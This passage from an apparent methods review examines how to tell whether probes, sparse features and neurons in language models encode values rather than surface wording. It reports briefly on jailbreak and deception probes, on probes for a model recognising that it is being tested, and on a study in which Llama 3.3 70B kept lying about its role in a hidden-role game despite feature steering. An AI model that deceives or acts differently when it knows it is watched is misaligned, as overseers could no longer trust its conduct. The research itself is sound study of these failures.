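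The baseline also needs as many labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a classifier on word counts to recognize toxic messages. Its AUC rose from 0.668 with 25 labels to 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with the full training set of about 5,000. Fixing the required margin beforehand also helps. Reblitz-Richardson's procedure requires the moral probe to beat the word-count baseline by at least ten percentage points.

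A keyword detector is cruder than a classifier trained on word counts, but it can catch cues that the classifier can't learn because they are missing from the training texts. A person who understands the task can list "duty", "obligation" and "ought to" without having seen them there.

A text embedding is a vector that another model computes to summarize a text. Training the same kind of classifier on it gives a baseline that can handle synonyms and some word order. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used an embedding called E5 to study what a user's request requires: outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. They trained probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right about all three requirements.

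| Test queries | Probes, four models | Single words and pairs | Words and character sequences | E5 embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| 220 with misleading wording | 58.2–62.3% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |

One misleading query states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, then asks for that number. The title makes it seem necessary to look up live inventory, but the query already contains the answer. The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points on ordinary queries to 20–24 on misleading ones. If the probes had relied on the same cues as the baselines, the lead should have shrunk.

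A probe can beat E5 without having found anything specific to the model, such as its preferences, because E5 dates from 2022 and a modern language model may represent the meaning of the queries better. A probe that only ties with a good embedding may still be detecting more than individual words, since the embedding may capture the moral content of the text too. But a tie gives no evidence that the probe has found anything a text encoder couldn't. This matters for value representations because two models can represent the meaning of an option equally well and prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues compared their preference probes with a text encoder for this reason.

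### Held-out topics, sources and vocabulary

Random splits put texts from the same source in both the training and the test data, so a probe can benefit from patterns specific to that source. Wang and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 70B on one set of harmful requests. It was 99.4% accurate on other requests from that set but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

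Part of such a collapse can come from the cutoff rather than the direction. Tsatsos set a cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful requests in his training collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another collection. The same probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84, so they had kept some of their ability to discriminate. A transfer test should therefore report both the AUC and the performance at a fixed cutoff.

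A probe may fail to transfer because the model represents the two things separately or because the probe learned cues specific to its training dataset. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained separate probes to detect when a model gives in to a user about facts and about opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, each probe had an AUC above 0.90 on its own kind of sycophancy, but on the other kind the fact probe fell to 0.61 and the opinion probe to 0.70. The researchers conclude that this model represents the two kinds more separately than Gemma 3 12B, where transfer was much better. But some of the drop may come from cues specific to each dataset, and they acknowledge that differences between the datasets probably remain.

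Another approach is to control the vocabulary of the test set. Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without using any labels from it. They used AUC to compare these probes with word counts on three versions of each test set: the original, one that excluded texts containing any of the 50 most predictive words, and one in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary.

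| Task | Classifier | Original | Without the 50 words | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | Word counts | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | Word counts | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
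| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the probe's lead grows once the obvious words are gone, which suggests that it picks up more than vocabulary. For jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), word counts beat the probe on both of the tests that could be run. The middle test wasn't possible because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so that test set can't be used to show that a jailbreak probe does more than detect words.

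The middle test is slightly biased against the word-count classifier, because Lee and Kondor chose the 50 words that classifier relied on most. If those words were also removed from the training texts, the classifier could learn to use the next-best cues.

### Texts that only resemble the target

A probe can also beat every text-only baseline and still respond to how something sounds. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Probes in four models reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of request absent from their training data, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

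He then tried requests from OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 on these, and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. For Llama 3.1 8B the margin was only 0.03. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of these errors may be due to wrong labels. The equivalent test of a benevolence probe would use texts that sound benevolent but aren't, such as the one about the neighbour who says they love to share but keeps the generator.

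Deception probes have a similar problem. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on honest texts that contained false statements, and the probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. In them, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers only, speaking as a medieval peasant, translating a deceptive line, or reciting one as an actor.

A probe may rely on a cue outside the text that the researcher wants to classify. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Tests tend to have a distinctive layout, and when the study varied layout and purpose separately in Llama 3.1 8B, it found that the probes may track the layout. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still distinguish instructions to lie from instructions to be honest when the responses stated nothing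 true or false, so they couldn't have been detecting lies in those cases. Values studies that use contrasting system prompts face the same risk, so their text-only baseline should include the prompt as well as the answer.

### A moral probe on 32 new questions

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, ran most of these controls while testing whether language models internally distinguish moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. The results show how much the last control matters. The scenarios came from three existing collections of moral judgments. Rule questions typically began "Given the social rule that" and named a norm, while consequence questions typically began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Both asked whether the action was acceptable. Shi crossed this framing with the correct verdict, acceptable or not, and put 180 training examples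 in each of the four cells.

One probe predicted the framing and another predicted the verdict, both from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Positions along the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.02 with the framing and 0.86 with the verdict. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Crossing framings with verdicts had therefore separated the two, but framing was still confounded with wording because each framing had its own stock phrases.

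On 240 test items from the same collections, the framing probe scored 100%, and so did word counts. Shi then wrote 32 new items by hand that avoided the stock phrases:

| Classifier | 240 original items | 32 new items | Number correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 10 | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 | 0.42–0.74 |
| Word counts, single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Word counts, with word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 | 0.28–0.61 |
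| Keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 | 0.58–0.87 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions in small samples. The probe's interval includes 0.5, and random guessing would get 19 or more right almost one time in five. Only the keyword detector did clearly better than guessing. Shi explains that a question has to signal its framing somehow, so some markers survived the rewriting.

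Shi reports that the probe beat the strongest word-count baseline by 0.156, but this is the gap to the baseline that includes word pairs. The single-word baseline scored higher, and the probe beat it by 0.094, or three items. If the probe's true accuracy on new wording is 0.594, a study would need about 220 new items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the probe from guessing.

In tests that held out one source at a time, the probe scored 1.00, 0.90 and 1.00 on three of the sources, but those sources phrase their questions in much the same way, so word counts could transfer between them too. On the fourth, where both framings begin with "Given that" and an excuse, the probe scored 0.517. Shi points out that the direction learned without this source still resembled the original one, with a cosine similarity of 0.835. Even so, the probe failed where the phrasing no longer revealed the answer,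 as a probe relying on word cues would.

Steering gave a more positive result. Shi added the framing direction to the stream and measured the shift in the log-probability difference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The average shift was 1.715, against 0.778 and 0.640 for two random directions of the same length. The framing direction therefore does something that arbitrary ones don't, although two random directions give little idea of how much such effects vary. A direction that detected only the stock phrases might well beat random directions too, since those phrases affect the verdict when they appear in the prompt. Directions for other features of the wording, such as whether the question names a person, would be a better comparison.

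Shi concludes that the models show "moral reasoning style sensitivity", meaning that they respond differently to two ways of asking, and leaves open whether they have internalized any style of moral reasoning. Shi also claims that the probe generalizes beyond the word statistics of its training templates, but 19 correct answers out of 32 are not enough to establish this.

### Decodable information and used information

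Even a probe score of 32 out of 32 would have shown only that the model's activations contain the distinction. Two of Shi's other results suggest that the model may not depend on the directions. Removing them at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. On neutral prompts, position along the framing direction had no detectable correlation with the style of reasoning the model adopted by itself (−0.056).

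Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made the general point with an experiment on BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction it found, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

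| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases begin, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Removing part of speech made its predictions much worse, and they recovered when the researchers restored that information and retrained the later layers. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property, though six is a small sample.

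The experiment removed information at one point in the network, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The result also depended slightly on the task, since removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% when the word to predict was hidden from BERT. A finding that information is "not used" therefore applies only to the point in the network and the behaviour tested.

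Erasing the coarse part-of-speech labels took repeated removal, 264 directions in all, whereas Shi removed only two. The lack of an effect in Shi's study is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the framing.

Encoding values can help a language model predict text even when those values play no part in its own choices. For example, representing whether a character in a story has just been generous helps the model predict how the other characters will react. A probe trained on such stories could outperform word counts, keywords and embeddings on new topics. This would show that the model distinguishes generous acts from selfish ones, but not how the model itself would divide $100.

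In the study of user requests, a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified what queries required more accurately than the model's own answers did. Choo and colleagues gave the model four worked examples and asked it to classify the 920 ordinary queries. It got all three requirements right for 68% of them, compared with 94% for the probe. The probe alone was entirely right on 30% of the queries, and the model alone on under 4%. The comparison favours the probe, which had trained on 1,600 labelled queries. Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads when it chooses a tool.

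## Testing whether a sparse feature or neuron responds to words alone

Unlike a probe, a sparse feature usually has no label until someone reads the texts that activate it most. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for features related to Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, the five foundations of a psychological theory of morality. For each feature, they ran 50,000 web documents through the model, took the 40 with the highest activation and extracted the text around each peak. GPT-5.1 read these snippets and wrote a label of five to ten words. They instructed it to describe the pattern neutrally first and to name a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong.

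Even this careful version can produce a wrong label. The label is based on forty documents, the most extreme 0.08% of the sample. These may share words as well as a theme, and nobody has looked for texts with the same theme that don't activate the feature.

A feature can also detect text about a behaviour without affecting the behaviour itself. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a hidden-role game in which lying helps a player win. The experimenters turned features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down, then all the way up, and the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a feature for "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop it from mentioning bananas. These observations are preliminary, and lying may depend on many features at once, but they suggest that feature labels are more reliable for topics than for behaviour.

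Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction had effects that nobody could have predicted from the label. A large multiple removed the disclaimers entirely, and at half that strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

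In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction, rather than from the texts that activate it most strongly. Such a description is still a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and it needs the same tests as any other.

### Inserting a few words into unrelated text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed tests of whether features that supposedly detect reasoning respond to words alone. Reasoning features pose much the same problem as value features, because written reasoning comes with stock words such as "wait" and "first".

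They began with the selection step that many studies use. They took 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

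The top 100 became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, which by convention is a medium to large difference.

Some studies name features with little further testing. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks the two features in each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and describes such features as "deception-associated". A feature that responded to a single word in the instruction could also be selected this way.

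Ma and colleagues then listed the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens (about 5% of a passage) at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting two-token phrases. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by the method that raised its activation most.

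| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues tested 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset. The share of candidates that reacted to the inserted tokens ranged from 45% to 90% across these configurations. Eight more configurations, which used different models or ranking measures, widened the range to between 43% and 96%.

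These figures include weak effects. Large effects were much less common, and at most 8% of the candidates in two older Gemma models showed one. In the main configuration with the most context-dependent features, the inserted tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning.

The comparison also lacks a control. Inserting any three words at the start of a passage disrupts it, so a third set of passages with unrelated words inserted in the same places would show how much of the increase comes from the disruption.

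### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that ignores inserted tokens may still respond to a style of phrasing. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to break the connection between each feature and reasoning:

1. Gemini read the feature's top tokens and passages and proposed what it might be detecting.
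2. It wrote five texts that fitted this pattern but contained no reasoning. A text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its highest value on real reasoning.
3. It paraphrased five of the feature's top reasoning passages, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and syntax. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value.
4. It repeated this until it had three counterexamples of each kind or had completed ten rounds, and then gave a verdict.

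One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left, written in the style of "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers." It was also strongly active on an account of how someone "comprehensively stocked the break room" and "thoroughly organized" the cables there, but nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the sticker solution that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic." Gemini classified the feature as a detector of first-person accounts of a procedure with adverbs such as "effectively".

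Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also found none among 117 features from three other models.

This is strong evidence that a feature isn't necessarily a reasoning feature just because it responds very differently to reasoning and other text. It is weaker evidence that none of these features has anything to do with reasoning. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, so even a fairly reliable feature could fail. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on features whose meaning is already settled, which would have shown how often the procedure rejects good ones. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts.

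Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately" counts as containing no reasoning, although the speaker works out a means to an end. One paraphrase about multiplication mentions that shortcuts exist but doesn't carry out any steps, so a real reasoning feature might well not activate on it.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the candidate features while Gemma 3 12B answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably damaged the model, and we can learn little from it about what those features encode.

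### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features that detect cues. Suppose that the activation during reasoning is the sum of a cue and some varied content:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for something that recurs in the same form, such as the word "wait". The content $g$ is random and spread evenly over $n$ other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The scaled content $b\,g$ has an average energy, or squared length, of $b^2$. Suppose also that the autoencoder already has one unit for each direction, so that it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. It chooses its activations $z$ to minimize

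$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions. The best solution treats each direction separately. It shrinks each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it loses little. The content is divided among $n$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt n$, and as $n$ grows, more of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits how much of the content's energy remains on average:

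$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{content}}\rVert^2}{b^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{2b}$$

For example, if $\lambda/b = 0.2$, the cutoff is $0.1b$:

| Directions ($n$) | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Upper bound on content kept | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.1b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | $0.05b$ | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | $0.033b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

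The exact values, which come from an intermediate step in the proof, show that the bound is loose. A cue that starts with as much energy as the content ($a = b$) keeps 81% of that energy in every row. A similar result holds for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of their largest activations instead of penalizing their total.

The theorem assumes that the cue has one direction and the content has many, so it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders must miss values. If a model encoded benevolence along a single stable direction, benevolence would take the place of $v_1$ and the autoencoder would keep it as easily as a word. The theorem also takes the autoencoder's directions as given, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn them. It therefore gives a reason for suspicion mainly about broad values that people express in many ways.

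If a value is spread across many features, each one could fail the tests even though the model represents the value well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for reasoning. A researcher can check for it by training a probe on the activations of all the candidate features together, then applying the insertion and paraphrase tests to the probe's output.

### Adapting the tests to moral features

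No study appears to have run these insertion and paraphrase tests on moral or value features. Yu and colleagues come closest. They computed a direction for each moral foundation as the difference in mean activations between short scenarios about the foundation and scenarios about breaches of social convention. They then selected the ten features in each layer whose directions were most similar to that direction.

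The researchers compared the scenarios' length and sentiment to rule out superficial differences. They also checked whether the selected features' directions were close to the embeddings of words from a moral dictionary, and treated closeness as evidence for a moral interpretation. But a feature that merely detects those words should be close to their embeddings too. Some of the labels also describe topics more than values. One Authority feature responds to "mentions of government and national leaders", and a text can mention leaders without expressing respect for their authority.

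Yu and colleagues treat steering as their main evidence. Steering with the sum of the ten features' directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, and in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation it had a stronger effect than the original direction. The features therefore influence how a model rates moral statements, but those statements contain moral vocabulary, so features that respond only to words could have the same effect.

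To adapt the procedure to values, the candidate features should come from a dataset in which the value and the wording vary separately. Reasoning passages and web text differ in almost every respect, so contrasting them selects many irrelevant features. Repeating the selection on a second dataset also helps, because in the Gemma 3 models the top 100 features for two reasoning datasets had only 11 to 32 in common.

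Inserting "honest" into a story may change what the story says about its characters, so the inserted words should go into text where nobody makes a moral decision. The table shows possible tests for a feature labeled "honesty".

| Test text | If it detects words | If it detects honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for changing a tyre, with "honest", "truth" and "frankly" inserted | Active | Quiet |
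| The same instructions, with "gentle", "river" and "mostly" inserted | Quiet | Quiet |
| The dealer had rebuilt the car after a crash. "To be honest, she's never had a scratch," he told the buyer. | Active | Quiet |
| The cashier gave him £20 too much in change, and he handed it back. | Quiet | Active |

People who haven't seen the activations should confirm that each paraphrase preserves the facts that make the act honest. The researcher should choose the number of test texts in advance and report how often the feature fails. Running the same tests on a feature whose meaning is well established, such as one that detects French, would show how many failures to expect from a good feature.

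### The value neurons of ValueLocate

These tests work equally well on individual neurons, which don't require an autoencoder. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present ValueLocate, a method for finding neurons associated with values, in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. The method covers the four groups of Schwartz's values: Openness to Change, Self-Transcendence (Universalism and Benevolence), Conservation and Self-Enhancement.

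GPT-4o wrote 640 descriptions of people who hold these values or their opposites, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. Each prompt paired a description with a question. For every neuron, Su and colleagues added up the activation over the tokens of the prompt and counted the neuron as active if the total was positive. They then compared how often it was active with descriptions of a value ($p^+$) and of its opposite ($p^-$):

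$$\delta = p^+ - p^-$$

A neuron with $\delta$ of at least 3% counts as promoting the value, and one at −3% or below as promoting the opposite.

In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer passed (at most 57), and most were in the middle layers. Su and colleagues take this to mean that a small subset of neurons strongly influences the model's values. But the share depends on the threshold, which they chose as a compromise between a strong effect and good text quality. Some neurons may also pass by chance. With 3,750 prompts on each side, a neuron that is active half the time would pass through sampling noise alone in about 1% of cases, though the risk is much lower for neurons that are nearly always or nearly never active. Repeating the selection with shuffled descriptions would show how many neurons pass by chance.

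The selected neurons may also respond to something other than the value. The prompt includes the description, so a neuron that detects words in the description can be selected. Su and colleagues reduced this risk by telling GPT-4o to avoid the names and keywords of the values. But descriptions of adventurous and cautious people will still tend to use different words. The prompt also told the model to forget who it was and adopt the "tone and attitude" of the description, so register and persona changed along with the value. Comparing prompted with unprompted answers can help separate these influences.

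To test whether the neurons have an effect, Su and colleagues changed each neuron's activation $m$ while the model answered questions:

$$m' = \begin{cases} m\,(1+\gamma\delta) & \text{if } \delta \ge 3\% \\ \min(0, m) & \text{if } \delta \le -3\% \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To push the model away from a value, they swapped the two groups. With their usual setting of $\gamma = 2$, a neuron at the threshold becomes only 6% more active, while the opposing neurons lose all their positive activation. Much of the effect may therefore come from silencing the opposing neurons, although larger values of $\gamma$ produced larger effects.

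In Llama 3.1 8B, editing neurons towards a value gave average scores of 4.08 to 4.68 out of 5, depending on the value group, and editing them away from it gave 1.20 to 2.30. When Su and colleagues edited 10 to 50 neurons at a time, the scores rose with the number of neurons, but editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

Random neurons are a weak control. Su and colleagues also tried three existing methods for finding important neurons, none of which was designed for values. For Openness to Change, the scores after editing in the two directions differed by 2.47 points with ValueLocate and 2.07 with the best of the other methods. So a method that isn't specific to values can still find neurons that shift these scores considerably. A stronger control would use the same 3% rule to select neurons that distinguish two tones of voice expressing the same value.

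The scores come from an LLM judge that rated how strongly the value was present in each answer, from 1 to 5. Su and colleagues chose open-ended answers because they think multiple-choice questions mainly show how well a model understands values. That concern is reasonable, but the judge's ratings don't distinguish what an answer recommends from how it sounds. An answer that praises adventure at length and then advises keeping the safe job could still score well on Openness to Change. Many of the questions ask "What would you do", so recording which option each answer settles on would show whether the edits changed any decisions.

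## Splitting a direction into value, vocabulary and instruction-following

If a researcher has a separate direction for the tone, vocabulary or obedience mixed into a value direction, they can try to subtract it:

$$v_{\perp} = v - (v^\top \hat s)\,\hat s$$

Here $\hat s$ is the unwanted direction, scaled to length one. The subtracted term is the projection of $v$ onto $\hat s$, and the operation is called orthogonalization because the remainder is perpendicular to $\hat s$. Orthogonalization uses the same arithmetic as ablation, but applies it once to $v$ instead of to the activations while the model runs.

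Suppose a benevolence direction consists of 3 units of value and 4 units of style, and the two axes are perpendicular. If a researcher knows the style axis exactly, subtracting the style component leaves the 3 units of value. The table shows the result when the estimated style axis is off by 20 degrees.

| Estimated style direction | Value left | Style left | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
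| 20° off, towards value | 1.36 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20° off, away from value | 3.93 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| 20° off, towards an unrelated property | 3.00 | 0.47 | −1.29 |

If the estimated style direction leans towards value, subtracting it removes more than half of the value and leaves a little of the opposite style. This error is to be expected when the style direction is extracted from ordinary gentle and curt texts, because gentle texts tend to recommend kinder things. If the remainder no longer changes the model's choices, the original direction may have been mostly style, or the subtraction may have removed the value. Extracting the style direction from gentle and curt versions of the same decision reduces the risk of removing value.

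Rescaling the remainder can hide how much was lost. The remainder in the second row, rescaled to the original length of 5, has 4.70 units of value and −1.71 of style, and it may steer the model quite well. A study should therefore report how much of the direction's length the subtraction removed.

Similar problems arise in work on image models. *RASteer* (2026) shows that the more two directions overlap, the further full subtraction moves the result from the original target, so it subtracts only a fraction. Subtracting half would leave the second row with 2.18 units of value, but also 1.75 of style. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that repeating the subtraction until no trace of a concept is left, as Elazar and colleagues did, can damage features correlated with that concept.

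Two other methods avoid subtracting one direction from another, though neither helps if the directions themselves are wrong. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares the target with the average of many classes instead of one neutral class, then suppresses the variation the classes share. For values, this would mean comparing benevolence with the average of all ten Schwartz values, which should cancel whatever all the value directions share. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives each overlapping direction its own coordinate, so a researcher can set one and hold the others fixed.

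### Reading a direction through the model's vocabulary

A researcher can also look for words in a direction directly. At the end of its computation, a language model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per token. This gives every token a score, or logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Vocabulary projection applies the same step to a direction:

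$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{LN}(v)\,W_U$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalization. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a sparse feature whose highest-scoring tokens are "Food" and "food", which researchers would interpret as encoding food. The best-known version of the method is the logit lens.

If "kindness" and "compassion" rank highest for a benevolence direction, then adding the direction pushes the model directly towards those words. This is good evidence that the direction is partly lexical, but it doesn't show that it is only lexical, since a model that valued kindness would probably also talk about it. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same method to show that a direction extracted for a different behaviour mostly concerned the system prompt and strict instruction-following.

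A list without value words is harder to interpret. A direction added at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B passes through another 14 layers, which can change it in ways the projection doesn't show. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task, can work even when the projection doesn't reveal the task. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that logit-lens readings predict quite well which concepts can be steered (correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models). It attributes this to the fact that the direction has to give the target token a high score. So when researchers measure success by whether certain words become more likely, a readable projection and successful steering are nearly the same thing.

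The lists are also noisy. *SV-Detect* (2026) warns that tokens appearing at only one layer are probably artifacts and recommends looking for patterns that several layers share.

### Value directions with and without a value prompt

Han and colleagues used both orthogonalization and vocabulary projection to compare two ways of extracting a value direction. They started with 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations, all relevant to Schwartz's values. Their main models were Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered the questions once with an empty system prompt and once with one instructing it to prioritize a particular value, such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. They made 500 of these prompts per value from five templates with 100 definitions each.

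GPT-4o-mini then classified each answer by whether it expressed the value. Its labels matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300. For each value, Han and colleagues computed two differences in means, one from the unprompted answers and one from the prompted ones. Each was the mean for answers that expressed the value minus the mean for answers that didn't.

This procedure suggests how instruction-following gets into the prompted direction. The instruction is present on both sides of the subtraction, so the effect of its presence cancels. But the answers that express the value are exactly the ones that followed the instruction, so instruction-following is perfectly confounded with the value.

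The unprompted direction may encode the topic of the conversation as well as the value, because without an instruction, whether an answer expresses Achievement depends largely on the question. In the paper's example pair, the answer that expresses Achievement is about getting a higher salary, and the other is about no longer measuring one's worth by productivity.

To see what the two directions have in common, Han and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each pair. If the directions are equally long, the result is simple:

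$$u_{\text{shared}} \propto v_{\text{unprompted}} + v_{\text{prompted}}, \qquad u_{\text{diff}} \propto v_{\text{unprompted}} - v_{\text{prompted}}$$

One end of the difference axis represents what is unique to the unprompted direction, and the other end represents what is unique to the prompted direction. If one direction is longer, the shared axis points closer to it.

The shared axis captures whatever both procedures detect, which isn't necessarily the value. Both use the same questions and judge, so any words or topics the judge associates with a value can end up on the axis.

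#### Questionnaire scores after orthogonalization

Han and colleagues tested the directions on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different priorities and asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar each person is to them. They also asked for free-form answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the gains from steering Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values. The last two rows use what remains of each direction after subtracting its projection onto the other.

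| Direction added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free-form, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted remainder | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the English questionnaire, the unprompted direction loses nearly all its effect, while the prompted one keeps more than half. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction contains additional information, which probably explains why it steers better.

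The contrast between the remainders is less informative than it looks. Orthogonalization subtracts a multiple of the other direction, which also subtracts some of that direction's effect. If effects simply add up, and the two directions are equally long and have cosine similarity $c$, the unprompted remainder should gain $1.86 - 2.44c$ and the prompted one $2.44 - 1.86c$. The gap between them is $0.58(1+c)$, where 0.58 is the prompted direction's original lead. Han and colleagues report that orthogonalization removed 32% to 73% of the length of the prompted directions, which implies a $c$ between 0.73 and 0.96 and a gap between 1.00 and 1.14. The observed gap of 1.08 is within this range. The model is crude, and both remainders gain more than it predicts, but it suggests that the gap comes mostly from the original lead and the overlap between the two directions.

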